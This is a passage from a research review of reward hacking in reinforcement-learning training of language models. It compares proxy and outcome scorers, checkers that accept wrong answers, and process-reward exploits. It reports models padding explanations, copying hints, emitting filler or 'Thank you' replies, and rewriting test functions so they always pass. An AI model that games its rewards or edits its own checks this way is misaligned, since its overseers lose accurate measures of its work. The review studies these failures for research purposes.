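**Selection error** is the probability that a scorer ranks two responses wrongly. We calculate it by taking every pair with different true rewards, counting 1 if the worse response scores higher, ½ if the two tie and 0 otherwise, and averaging. Four explanations make six pairs. The sufficiency proxy gives the all-ten explanation the same score as the perfect one (½) and a higher score than the one-feature explanation (1). It ranks the other four pairs correctly, so its selection error is 1.5 / 6 = 0.25. The outcome-only score ties all six pairs, so its selection error is 0.5, the same as a coin flip. A scorer that gave every explanation its true reward minus 0.3 would have a selection error of 0, because the ranking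 would be unchanged.

The team also measured whether each scorer gives more than the true reward on average, which they call optimistic, or less, which they call pessimistic. In the example, the sufficiency proxy is optimistic by about 0.19.

They measured these before training by running the scorers on prepared explanations, including faithful, partial, padded and irrelevant ones. In this audit, the sufficiency proxy had a selection error of 0.208, and the outcome-only score had one of 0.504. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on the exact reward and on seven degraded versions of it, while the exact scorer graded every rollout. Before this training, but after supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 0.731 on 96 held-out cases. Where a table cell has two values, they come from two runs with different random seeds.

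| Scorer used in training | Flaw | Selection error | Average gap from true reward | True reward after training | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0 | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 |
| Sufficiency | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.209 | +0.185 | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 |
| Recall only | Leaves out precision | 0.193 | +0.052 | 0.692 | 75 |
| Outcome only | Checks only the stated decision | 0.453 | +0.163 | 0.714 | 137 |
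| 5% noise | Randomly miscounts cited features | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0.821 | 0 |
| 15% noise | Same | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 |
| 30% noise | Same | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0.641 | 0 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as one | 0.036 | +0.020 | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 |
| Outdated policy | Lacks one rule | 0.066 | −0.083 | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 |
| Language-model judge | Model identifies the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 0.865 | 26 |

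The selection errors in the table come from a second audit, which used the kind of policies the model trained on. The team ran this audit after these training runs, so it wasn't a forecast of their results.

Training on the exact reward raised the true score from 0.731 to an average of 0.871, so the model could learn the task when the scorer was right. This arm can also reveal problems with the optimiser. With an earlier recipe that didn't limit the size of updates, one run on the exact reward fell to 0.401. Without this arm, researchers could easily mistake such a collapse for reward hacking.

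The sufficiency arm shows over-optimisation. On the held-out cases, the proxy ended at 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667. The model learned to pad its explanations with extra features. One explanation late in training cited eight features, only three of which were relevant, and scored 1.00 on the proxy and 0.55 on the true reward. Arunkumar and colleagues measure damage relative to the exact-reward arm, and for this run it is 0.204. Only 0.064 of that is a decline from the starting score, and the rest is improvement the model failed to make.

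The outcome-only arm failed because it had almost no learning signal. Nearly every rollout contained the right decision, so the reward reached 1.000 almost immediately and 137 of the 150 steps produced no update. The true reward ended at 0.714, within the margin of error of its starting value. The prompt already included the decision, so this outcome check was unusually easy to pass. A maths answer is much harder to get right, so the result doesn't show that outcome rewards fail this way in general.

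The arm with 15% noise ended with about as low a true score as the sufficiency arm, and the two scorers had similar selection errors. That final score therefore doesn't distinguish the two arms, but the proxy curves do, because the sufficiency score rose above the true reward while the noisy score stayed below it. This noise did more harm than the 20% noise in the Python experiment because it affected each of the ten features separately, so about 80% of explanations (1 − 0.85¹⁰) had at least one feature miscounted.

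The study also shows why training rewards aren't comparable across arms. One outdated-policy run ended with a training reward of 0.458 and a true score of 0.840, while a sufficiency run had a perfect training reward of 1.000 but a true score of only 0.667.

### How far the audit can predict damage

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a simple formula to their 13 runs with degraded scorers:

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a learning signal

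The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic scorers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, the formula gives 1.81 × 0.209 × 0.547, or about 0.21, close to the actual 0.204. For the outcome-only run, it gives 0.07, less than half the actual 0.158.

The formula's constants no longer fit when the team rewrote the training code and repeated the experiment with other settings and a second model. The original formula predicted damage of 0.311 for the first sufficiency run on the new code, but the measured damage was 0.084. Across all ten new sufficiency runs, damage ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with an average of 0.218 in the original two, and it exceeded two standard errors in only seven of the ten. None of the explanations the team tested, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision, accounted for the smaller effect.

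The direction of the results was more reliable. Padding increased in all the new sufficiency runs, and optimistic scorers again did more damage than pessimistic ones at the same selection error. The experiment was less informative on 14 real access-control policies, where even the exact-reward arm had no signal in 85 of 150 steps and none of the damage was distinguishable from zero.

The audit is also limited to detecting flaws that its test responses expose. The prepared explanations included padded ones, and padding was the exploit the model later found. If the designers hadn't thought of padding, the sufficiency proxy would have looked considerably safer. An audit takes few resources and is worth running before training, but it can't replace tracking the true reward during training.

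### Length, steps, entropy and truncation

When the true reward is impractical to compute at every step, researchers can monitor changes in behaviour instead. Response length is the easiest to measure, but hacking can increase it, decrease it or leave it looking normal. In the legal experiment, average responses grew from 136 tokens to about 250 because the proxy rewarded length. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* reports that responses shrank from 511 tokens to 46 in a model trained on a single harmful example. The drop began before accuracy fell, so length gave an early warning in that case.

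In the access-control experiment, the padded explanations got slightly shorter, as did those in the exact-reward arm. The number of cited features separated the two arms much more clearly, rising from 6.0 to 7.5 in one sufficiency run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the other, but falling in both exact-reward runs. Counting reasoning steps could help in the same way if the scorer rewards extra steps, but the count needs to be compared with the true reward because a model may also write more steps when it has learned to check its work.

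Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability across possible next tokens, and a sharp fall means its responses have become nearly identical. *Headroom-Drift Replay* (2026) treats this collapse as a practical sign of wider training failure, but notes that a later collapse doesn't by itself show that learning was more stable. Responses can also become less varied without any exploit. In the overfitting study by Chen and colleagues, the chance of solving a hard problem at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6% between the fifth and twentieth training passes, while accuracy on a single attempt stayed at about 37%.

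Truncation, where a response reaches the length limit before it ends, is just as ambiguous. In *Diagnosing Unsupervised RL for Compressing Mathematical Reasoning* (2026), truncation fell as accuracy improved, but the model then collapsed as training continued. In the legal experiment, the model may have learned to avoid answering, or the 256-token limit may have cut off answers it would have given. Sahoo and Shenk note that testing the trained model with a higher limit would distinguish the two, but they didn't run that test.

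### A detector that raised false alarms

In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to automate the diagnosis. They used a language model to write reward functions for agents in grid worlds and simulated robots, but did not fine-tune the language model itself. After a short trial run, their detector flagged reward hacking if the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. The language model then revised the reward function.

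The rule can catch real exploits, such as when a reward function gave 0.02 for every step forward and the agent learned to walk in circles while completing only about 5% of its tasks. But in two running and hopping tasks, it raised a false alarm after every trial. These tasks have no yes-or-no measure of success, so the software always recorded a success rate of 0, while rewards were around 2,000. The language model responded to the warnings by repeatedly removing useful parts of the reward.

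The detector may also have done harm in a grid world called KeyCorridor, where success rose from 71% to 100% when the team removed it. They attribute this to false alarms, but each figure is an average of only three runs. Success fell from 71% to 18% when the team removed a different warning that could never have been triggered in these short trials, so chance can evidently produce differences this large.

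Adjusting the reward cutoff didn't solve the problem either. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 increased average success from 80% to 99% in one grid world but reduced it from 74% to 48% in KeyCorridor, and results varied widely between runs. A fixed cutoff compares two quantities on unrelated scales at a single point in training, and an agent that has just started to learn from a dense reward can also have a high reward and little success.

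For the running and hopping tasks, the team replaced the rule with one that warned if the reward stagnated or fell during a trial. The new rule stopped the false alarms about hacking, but it can't detect hacking, because the reward also rises when an agent exploits it.

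## Is a correctness-only reward itself free of hacking?

The outcome-only arm is the baseline for every dense and hybrid arm, so a flaw in the answer check can distort every comparison in a study. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic checkers, gives good reasons to doubt that such checks are as hard to exploit as many researchers have assumed. It cites an earlier paper that called exact answer matching unhackable.

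An outcome reward can fail because the checker accepts wrong answers, the model reaches right answers through invalid reasoning, or the model can alter the checker. These flaws bias a sparse-versus-dense comparison in different ways and need different remedies.

### Checkers that accept wrong answers

Checkers differ in whether they err more by rejecting correct answers or by accepting wrong ones. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a rule-based program rejected 10.4% of correct answers to MATH problems but accepted no wrong ones. A language model checking answers to the same problems rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones.

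If these errors were random, they would only weaken learning, as in the experiment by Plesner and colleagues. The learning signal would keep 1 − n − a of its strength, where n is the rate of false rejections and a is the rate of false acceptances. This fraction is 0.90 for the rule-based program and 0.50 for the language model. The outcome can be much worse when the model being trained learns to trigger the errors. In one training run in the survey, 94% of responses became the phrase "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as correct.

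*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) studied this kind of failure in a task where a program can compute the true reward exactly. Each prompt gives six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with a pair. If 1 becomes 21 and 2 becomes 12, for example, then 112122 becomes 212112211212. The checker compares only the last two digits of the model's answer with those of the right answer. Every prompt also includes a hint in which the last two digits are right but the first ten are not, so a model that copies the hint gets full reward for a wrong answer.

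The team fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter model on a mixture of correct solutions, copied hints and answers that fail the check. They then trained it with GRPO for 20 rounds. In some runs they also audited accepted answers by giving the trainer the true label. The table shows results on test prompts, averaged over five runs for each trained model.

| Model | Accepted by checker | Correct | Accepted but wrong |
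|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO, a quarter of accepted answers audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |

All three trained models satisfy the checker about 99% of the time, although one is almost always wrong and the other two are almost always right. Someone who looked only at the training reward would think ordinary GRPO had nearly solved the task.

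GRPO can't correct the problem because it gives copied and correct answers in a group the same advantage. Suppose a group of eight contains three answers copied from hints, two correct answers and three rejected answers. Each of the five accepted answers gets an advantage of about +0.77, so the update reinforces copying three times and solving the task twice. As copying becomes more common, it gets a growing share of the reinforcement. In simulations of a much simpler model, correctness rose throughout training when errors initially made up 10% of accepted answers. It rose and then fell when they initially made up 30%, and fell from the beginning when they made up 50%.

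The audits identify which accepted answers are wrong. From these, the trainer estimates the parameter change that would make accepted errors more common, removes the part that would affect the overall acceptance rate, and moves the model in the opposite direction. Since this checker never rejects a correct answer, reducing accepted errors without lowering acceptance must produce more correct answers. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took about 72 labels per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. A simpler correction that skipped the removal step learned more slowly at first but ended with 98.4% correct under full auditing, so the true labels seem to matter more than the exact method of using them.

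Moya and colleagues planted this exploit by putting the hint in every prompt and training the model on examples of copying. The experiment therefore shows that an outcome reward can make an existing exploit dominant, but not how often models discover exploits on their own.

The paper also proves that one can't detect accepted errors from the training prompts, responses, rewards and gradients alone, because this record would look the same whether the accepted answers were right or wrong. Detecting them requires other information about correctness, which reading the responses or running additional tests can provide.

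### Weak tests that did little harm

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a real set of programming problems whose original tests, about three per problem, let some wrong programs pass. One arm trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these tests, and the other used about 105 additional tests per problem instead. The arms were otherwise the same, with five runs of 400 steps each.

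The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but on held-out problems the arm with stronger tests was only 0.20 points ahead, and Zhang's 95% upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points. The additional tests were also used to score the held-out problems, which should have favoured the arm that trained on tests of that kind, so the small gap is fairly convincing evidence that the weak tests did little harm. Two other model families also showed little harm.

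Zhang audited all 2,821 rewarded programs that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones, and confirmed that only about 48% were wrong. The share of rewarded errors stayed flat during training, so the model apparently didn't learn to exploit gaps in the original tests.

These results most likely differ because one trick worked on every digit problem, whereas the wrong programs were specific to particular tasks. Egashira and colleagues found that the damage from a trigger depended on how often the model already produced it and how much advantage it gave. A bug that happens to pass three tests on one problem rarely helps with the next. Zhang's runs were short and used small models, so longer training might still produce a more general trick.

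Shortcuts can also arise without a planted hint. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark that asked models to infer a rule from labelled examples but checked only the predicted labels. Trained models learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule, and one model did this on up to 74% of hard tasks.

How a faulty checker biases a sparse-versus-dense comparison depends on how the study measures accuracy. If the same checker scores the finished models, the outcome arm's exploits count as correct answers and inflate its accuracy. If a more accurate test scores them, the dense arm may do better because its reward didn't depend on the faulty checker, and readers may credit step-by-step feedback for a gain that a better answer check would also have produced. A fixed-weight hybrid still includes the faulty check, at weight 1 − λ. False rejections can also favour the dense arm, because a step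 scorer may reward correct work that the answer check marks as wrong.

### Right answers from unsound reasoning

Even a perfect answer check does not assess the reasoning behind an answer. This is a flaw only if the designers want valid reasoning as well as right answers.

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues made the first comprehensive comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K. One version learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer, and another learned to imitate complete human solutions. Human annotators then looked for mistakes in solutions with right answers.

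The outcome-trained model's final answer was wrong 23.5% of the time, and the imitation-trained model's was wrong 22.3% of the time. Among solutions with correct final answers, 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the imitation-trained model's contained a reasoning mistake. Therefore, about 61% of the outcome-trained model's solutions and 69% of the imitation-trained model's were correct throughout. The gap between the models is about 1 point when only final answers are graded, and about 7 points when the reasoning must also be correct.

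These percentages are imprecise because the annotators often disagreed. The rate for the outcome-trained model ranges from 7.9% if both annotators had to find a mistake to 31.7% if one was enough. The paper's example of a mistake has correct arithmetic but includes the nonsensical statement that someone "goes out 6 face masks every day", so some of these errors may be in the wording more than the logic.

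The two models differed in training method as well as feedback, since only the outcome-trained one used reinforcement learning. A closer comparison is between the imitation-trained model before and after outcome-based training was added. Final-answer errors fell from 22.3% to 20.2%, while reasoning errors rose from 11.4% to 12.1%, an increase that could easily be chance. This suggests that the outcome reward failed to improve the reasoning, but not that it made the reasoning worse.

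Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, studied the same problem with harder mathematics. A "Miracle Step" is a jump from confused or invalid work to a correct result. Other unsound solutions reach the correct answer by coincidence, such as by cancelling the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4.

Mang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 200 steps on an outcome reward. In a second arm, they replaced the outcome reward with a 0-to-10 score that another model assigned using a marking scheme written for each problem. Four human annotators checked solutions from both arms.

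| Human-checked solutions | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 403 | 457 |
| Sound reasoning | 251 | 304 |
| Unsound reasoning | 152 (38%) | 153 (33%) |

Unsound solutions produced 38% of the outcome-trained model's right answers and 33% of the rubric-trained model's, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The rubric-trained model produced more sound solutions, but almost as many unsound ones. The paper's headline result, a 71% drop in Miracle Steps, relies on Gemini 2.5 Pro to classify the mistakes. Gemini was stricter than the annotators and rejected about one in six of the solutions they considered sound. It also found some kinds of minor mistakes more often in the rubric-trained model, including errors that didn't affect the answer.

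Some Miracle Steps probably come from memory. When Mang and colleagues asked the model for an answer without any working, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with Miracle Steps, compared with 63% for problems with other unsound solutions. An outcome reward gives a remembered answer the same score as a derived one, if both are correct. The human labels cover only the two trained models, so they don't show whether outcome training made unsound reasoning more common.

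A comparison that measures only final answers can therefore miss a benefit of dense feedback. Grading the reasoning with the same scorer used in training can overstate the benefit, because the model trained with dense feedback may have learned what that scorer rewards.

### Checkers the model can alter

Some models can edit the tests that determine their reward. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of the training results in *Countdown-Code*, only two of eight models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone. *Countdown-Code* also fine-tuned six models on solutions from a stronger model, 1.2% of which cheated. Two of the six then began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. A difference between ablation arms could therefore come from earlier training data, or from whether a run happened to discover the exploit.

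*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) let models rewrite a test function, and they replaced its checks with print statements that always pass. One model cheated on 99.9% of its attempts and solved only 1.2% of the problems. Models learned to cheat most easily when honest solutions rarely earned a reward. The paper acknowledges that this setup isn't typical of real coding systems, and that restricting the model's permissions is generally simpler than the remedy it proposes.

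This means that comparisons of sparse and dense rewards can mislead. Partial credit rewards honest work more often, so it might delay cheating and look like the cure, even though locking the test file would have prevented the cheating altogether. If the partial credit comes from the same tests, the loophole remains open. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, found that all-or-nothing and per-test rewards led to similar final levels of hacking in an exploitable coding task.

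Uesato and colleagues argue that process feedback removes the incentive to tamper, because it rewards each action based on a person's judgement of that action rather than on the action's later effects. This argument may hold for human judgements that the model can't influence, but it doesn't cover dense rewards that a program computes from files the model can edit.

### What the outcome arm can control for

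An outcome-only arm can still control for the effects of reinforcement learning, the training questions and the answer check. If a hybrid arm differs from it only by an added step score, comparing the two shows what that score contributes with this checker. The comparison doesn't show how much hacking step scores cause relative to a flawless reward. The outcome-only arm can also perform badly without any hacking, because it learns nothing from groups in which every sampled answer is wrong.

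For code, the second measure should be a set of hidden tests that never affect training and run where the model can't edit them. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) compares checkers on 100 programs known to be wrong. A checker that accepted printed output passed 55 of them. Requiring the program to return the right value reduced this to 26, and adding hidden tests reduced it to 0. A model in training may still make mistakes that those 100 programs don't contain, so researchers should also read samples of its code.

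For mathematics, researchers should check the reasoning in a random sample of right answers from every arm, without knowing which arm produced each one. Reporting the share with sound reasoning alongside overall accuracy shows whether a gain comes from better solutions or from more lucky ones. Accuracy alone can't identify the source of a gain. In *PRIME* (2026), for example, adding a check of the reasoning to the reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 37.1% to 41.7%, which the paper attributes to fewer lucky guesses. The result fits that explanation, but the additional feedback could also have helped the model in other ways.

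When a task has a known correct derivation, a program can check a solution against it. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) counts a solution as correct only if both the steps and the answer match the reference.

Checking the written steps doesn't always reveal how the model found its answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) measured whether a model's reasoning could be verified and whether it affected the answer. On tasks where both scores were low after training, models trained to answer without written reasoning improved about as much as those trained to write it out. A sound derivation on such a task is useful to a reader but weak evidence that the model relied on it.

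## What do models exploit when step-by-step scores are added?

The method of combining step scores from a process reward model (PRM) largely determines which shortcut the trained model learns. Summing the scores rewards extra steps, while averaging them can reward splitting or merging steps. Other exploits depend on flaws the PRM does not detect, and no formula for combining the scores removes them all.

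### Padding when scores are summed

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports an early controlled test that trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on maths problems with Proximal Policy Optimization. Every trained arm in the table included an outcome reward of 5 for a correct answer, and most also included scores from a process reward model (PRM), which gave each step at most 1. The step scores' nominal share of the reward is therefore λ = 1/6, but six steps that score 0.9 each earn 5.4, more than a correct answer does.

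| Reward | Accuracy on MATH | Passes through the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 24.90% | – |
| Outcome only | 30.58% | 5 |
| Outcome + summed step scores | 11.16% | 1 |
| Outcome + normalised step scores | 29.66%, later 12.36% | 2, later 5 |
| Outcome + clipped step scores | 30.30% | 5 |
| Outcome + step differences | 30.68% | 5 |
| Outcome + clipped step differences | 31.44% | 5 |

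Adding the raw step scores made the model much worse than it was before training. The paper reports this arm's result after one pass because performance got worse in later passes.

When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, the trained model wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which scored 0.98 and 0.93 although they contained no mathematics. Later steps were just a single word or an emoji, and even these scored between 0.12 and 0.20. The whole response earned 146.42.

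Gao and colleagues then tested the reward without training a model. They padded a correct solution by adding meaningless steps such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence. When the step scores were summed, the first two kinds of padding earned a much higher total than the original solution. Two common remedies failed. Deducting from the score for each step could still favour all three kinds of padding, and dividing the total by the number of steps favoured solutions that repeated the last sentence enough times.

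This test shows that the reward favours padding, and the training run shows that a model finds and uses the opportunity.

The same exploit occurs outside mathematics. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, a model learning to judge responses began repeating the same criticisms. Its output grew very long, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. In response, the team told the scorer to check for repeated arguments first. Clay and colleagues similarly had their partial-credit judge deduct 0.3 when a response repeated its reasoning without reaching the right answer.

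### Testing the cause by changing the formula

If padding raises the reward because the total of the step scores can grow without limit, limiting that total should prevent the collapse, even if the scorer still overrates empty steps. Gao and colleagues tried two ways to limit it.

Clipping sets a threshold η and pays a step with score p

min(p − η, 0)

A step above the threshold earns nothing and a step below it loses something, so adding a step can never raise the total.

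The difference method pays each step its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score and the last step gets nothing, because the answer check already covers it. For a solution with K steps, the total is

(p₁ − p₂) + (p₂ − p₃) + … + (p_{K−2} − p_{K−1}) + p_{K−1} = p₁

In this telescoping sum, every score after the first is added once and subtracted once, leaving only the first. Adding filler steps after the first therefore doesn't change the total. Likewise, the rewards from step k onwards add up to p_k, so the optimiser still credits each step with its own score but no longer credits it for the number of steps that follow.

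Both methods prevented the collapse while keeping the same kind of scorer and the same answer check, which is good evidence that the collapse happened because step scores could add up without limit. Normalising the step scores without limiting their sum only delayed the decline.

The evidence that the repaired step scores improved the model is weaker. The best arm beat the outcome-only arm by 0.86 percentage points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems, which could be chance. Across six models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, the difference ranged from −0.42 to +0.86 points when the models gave their most probable answers. When the models sampled their answers at random, all six did better with the step scores, by 0.4 to 1.8 points. The step scores may therefore help slightly, but the repairs mostly restored accuracy to the level the answer check achieved alone.

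In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) found a similar collapse with a different scorer and optimiser. Their method, PURE, replaces the sum of step scores with the minimum, on the principle that a solution is only as good as its worst step. Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, and later steps get 0. In practice, they used a smooth approximation that gives most of the weight to low scores.

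In one experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained only on step scores from a process reward model. When the step scores were summed, training collapsed at step 25, and by step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 39.5% before training. When the minimum step score was used instead, training remained stable for more than 200 steps, and the best saved version of the model averaged 49.3%. A comparison run trained only on outcome rewards reached 48.3%.

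In one of their training examples, the model wrote three planning steps and then six solution steps, several of which were incorrect. Under the sum, the planning steps got advantages of +2.54, +1.57 and +0.82, while the solution steps got negative ones. Repeated updates like this taught the model to plan without solving the problem. Under the minimum, all nine steps got advantages between −0.05 and −0.32.

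The updates under the sum were also several times larger, which confounds the comparison. Large updates can destabilise training whatever they reward, so an arm with the summed scores scaled down would make the comparison cleaner. Still, the summed reward would encourage planning without solving, and instability alone probably wouldn't produce that behaviour.

### What a limited total leaves open

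The minimum-score run eventually failed too. At step 270, the process reward rose while the rate of correct answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you" or "Happy Birthday", or to write nothing. The PRM scores each step from left to right, with no information about whether more text follows, so it gave these replies high scores.

The earlier problem about Ana's pens shows why each formula has its own weakness. Suppose the scorer gives 0.90 to each filler step and to a polite non-answer. The table shows the dense part of the reward, with a clipping threshold of 0.9.

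| Response (step scores) | Sum | Average | Minimum | Clipped sum | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution (0.98, 0.97, 0.96) | 2.91 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Late slip (0.98, 0.96, 0.10) | 2.04 | 0.68 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.98 |
| Late slip and ten filler steps | 11.04 | 0.85 | 0.10 | −0.80 | 0.98 |
| "Thank you" (0.90) | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Only the sum ranks the padded solution first, but the average still rewards padding a solution that contains a mistake. The minimum gives "Thank you" nearly as much as a correct solution, and far more than a real attempt with one mistake. Clipping gives "Thank you" the same score as the correct solution, and the difference method gives that same score to a solution with a late mistake as to the correct one. All of these formulas therefore need an answer check.

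Cheng and colleagues found that checking answers to about 800 of the 8,000 training problems was enough to stabilise the minimum-score arm. The model's average score rose to 53.3%. Nearly all of its lead over the other two arms came from one benchmark of 40 competition problems, on which it scored 82.5% and they scored 60%. On the remaining four benchmarks, all three arms averaged between 45% and 46%. The experiment is therefore better evidence that checking a small share of answers can prevent hacking than that it improves mathematical ability.

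Even this combination failed in a run that used a different model and doubled the process rewards. Long, repetitive responses began to pass the answer check, and training collapsed within five updates.

### Splitting, merging and appending

*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) describes three more exploits that appeared while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The scorer was a language model that examined each step and then gave a yes-or-no verdict on the whole solution.

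One of their rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of correct steps and 60% to the verdict. The model learned to split simple operations into many small steps, which raises that share without fixing any mistakes. For example, if two steps in a ten-step solution are wrong, the share of correct steps is 0.80. Splitting the eight correct steps into 28 raises it to 28/30, or 0.93. In one example from the paper, a solution grew from 19 steps to 39 between training steps 80 and 270. Both versions reached the right answer, but this reward had the lowest accuracy of the four formulas the team compared.

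Another formula had the opposite effect and led the model to write whole solutions as one step. It gave each correct step +1/K and each incorrect step −1/K, where K is the number of steps, and credited every token with the value of its own step plus all later steps. Before normalisation, the tokens in four correct steps would get 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, but if the model wrote the same text as a single step, every token would get 1.

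Cheng and colleagues also saw solutions shrink to a single step when their baseline penalised solutions with more steps. Dividing by the number of steps can therefore encourage either more steps or fewer, depending on where in the calculation it occurs.

The most damaging exploit in *ScalePRM* was adding an easy problem and solving it correctly, which was unrelated to the number of solution steps. In one response, the model answered 2.5 to a problem about a morning walk, when the correct answer was 204, then added a simple matrix multiplication and got it right. The scorer gave the response full marks. With the two scorers that examined individual solution steps, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 training steps, while benchmark accuracy fell to nearly zero. A scorer that gave only a verdict also failed, but not until about training step 400.

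In these runs, the reward was only the scorer's final verdict, so dense feedback can't have caused the failure. It came from using a learned scorer instead of an exact answer check. Rahman and colleagues stopped the exploit by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it. With this rule, the model trained on their best scorer averaged 47.4% on six benchmarks, compared with 43.9% for a model trained on an exact answer check. A learned scorer can therefore be useful without known answers, at least once its designers have found and closed the obvious loopholes.

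### Reasoning that only looks right

Rules about format and step counts can't help when the scores for the reasoning itself are wrong. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition problems using only PRM scores. The reward rose above 0.9 while accuracy stayed below 4%, and the team attributed 43% of the reward gain to changes in style. These problems are very hard for such a small model, so the near-perfect reward without a matching improvement in accuracy is stronger evidence of reward hacking than the low accuracy alone.

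The exploit depended on the scorer. With one PRM, the last step's score determined the whole reward, and the model learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. With another, the lowest step score determined the reward, and the model learned to write very little, since a nearly empty response contains few mistakes. This second exploit resembles the late failure of the minimum-score run in *Stop Summation*. *VeriGate* gives an example of the first, a neatly structured solution with a high process score and a wrong answer, and proposes gating as a fix.

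Cheng and colleagues conclude that hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only source of reward. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) disputes this with a comparison that changed only the reward source. Two Qwen2.5-Math models showed no signs of hacking when the scorer was trained without supervision. With a scorer trained with standard supervision, training collapsed within 50 steps on the 7-billion-parameter model and after several hundred on the 1.5-billion one. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, however, models exploited both scorers before training ended. "Inevitable" seems too strong for training runs of ordinary length, although a longer run might still have exposed a weakness in the unsupervised scorer.

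Scorers that aren't neural networks can also have this problem. *WorkForceAgent-R1* (Zhuang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) trained agents to operate workplace software through a web browser. The standard reward was 1 if the agent's action exactly matched a reference action, and 0.1 if only the type of action was right. The paper also tried a dense reward based on how closely the text of the two actions matched.

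The dense reward quickly reached about 0.6 and then fluctuated, while response length fell almost to zero. The agent had stopped reasoning and kept repeating the most common action in its prompts, a click on one particular page element. This scores well on text similarity because two clicks look alike even when their targets differ. For example, click('a324') and click('a187') share 10 of their 13 characters, although the wrong click may be useless.

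A third version required the type of action to match exactly and used text similarity only for the details. The agent then kept writing actions endlessly after the point where its response should have ended. The standard reward deducted 0.9 for this behaviour. If the dense version lacked that deduction, its absence could explain the endless actions better than the density of the reward. The standard reward also gave small amounts of partial credit, including 0.1 for correct formatting, so the experiment compares coarse with fine partial credit and has no arm that rewards only the outcome.

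### Bonuses that leave the best policy unchanged

This problem arose in reinforcement learning long before language models. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a 1998 experiment in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle. The designers rewarded it for riding towards a goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point. Each lap earned more reward, just as each filler step does when a designer sums PRM scores.

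Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of bonus that avoids this. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might estimate how close the agent is to the goal. For moving from state s to state s′, the agent gets

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count and is usually 1 for language models. This is **potential-based shaping**. Riding away from the goal now costs as much as riding towards it earned, so a full circle earns no bonus. With γ = 1, the bonuses over a whole episode telescope to

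Φ(end) − Φ(start)

For a language model, the state is the question plus everything written so far, so all rollouts for a question have the same starting potential. If the final potential is also the same for every rollout, normally 0, then shaping adds the same constant to every total and can't change which response is best. A designer can easily break this condition by using PRM scores as potentials and keeping the score of the finished solution. That score then remains in the total, so a wrong answer with a high PRM score can get a higher total than a correct one.

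Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the task, any added bonus that doesn't have this form may make a worse policy score highest.

The difference method of Gao and colleagues is close to potential-based shaping but doesn't satisfy the condition. Its rewards add up to the score of the first step. The model writes that step, so the total varies between rollouts.

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, measured how much this matters. They used VersaPRM, a dataset of about 84,000 existing solutions to 5,750 questions, in which each line of reasoning is labeled +1 or −1. They added these labels to the reward for a correct answer and checked which solutions had the highest total for their question. The table shows each category as a share of all solutions.

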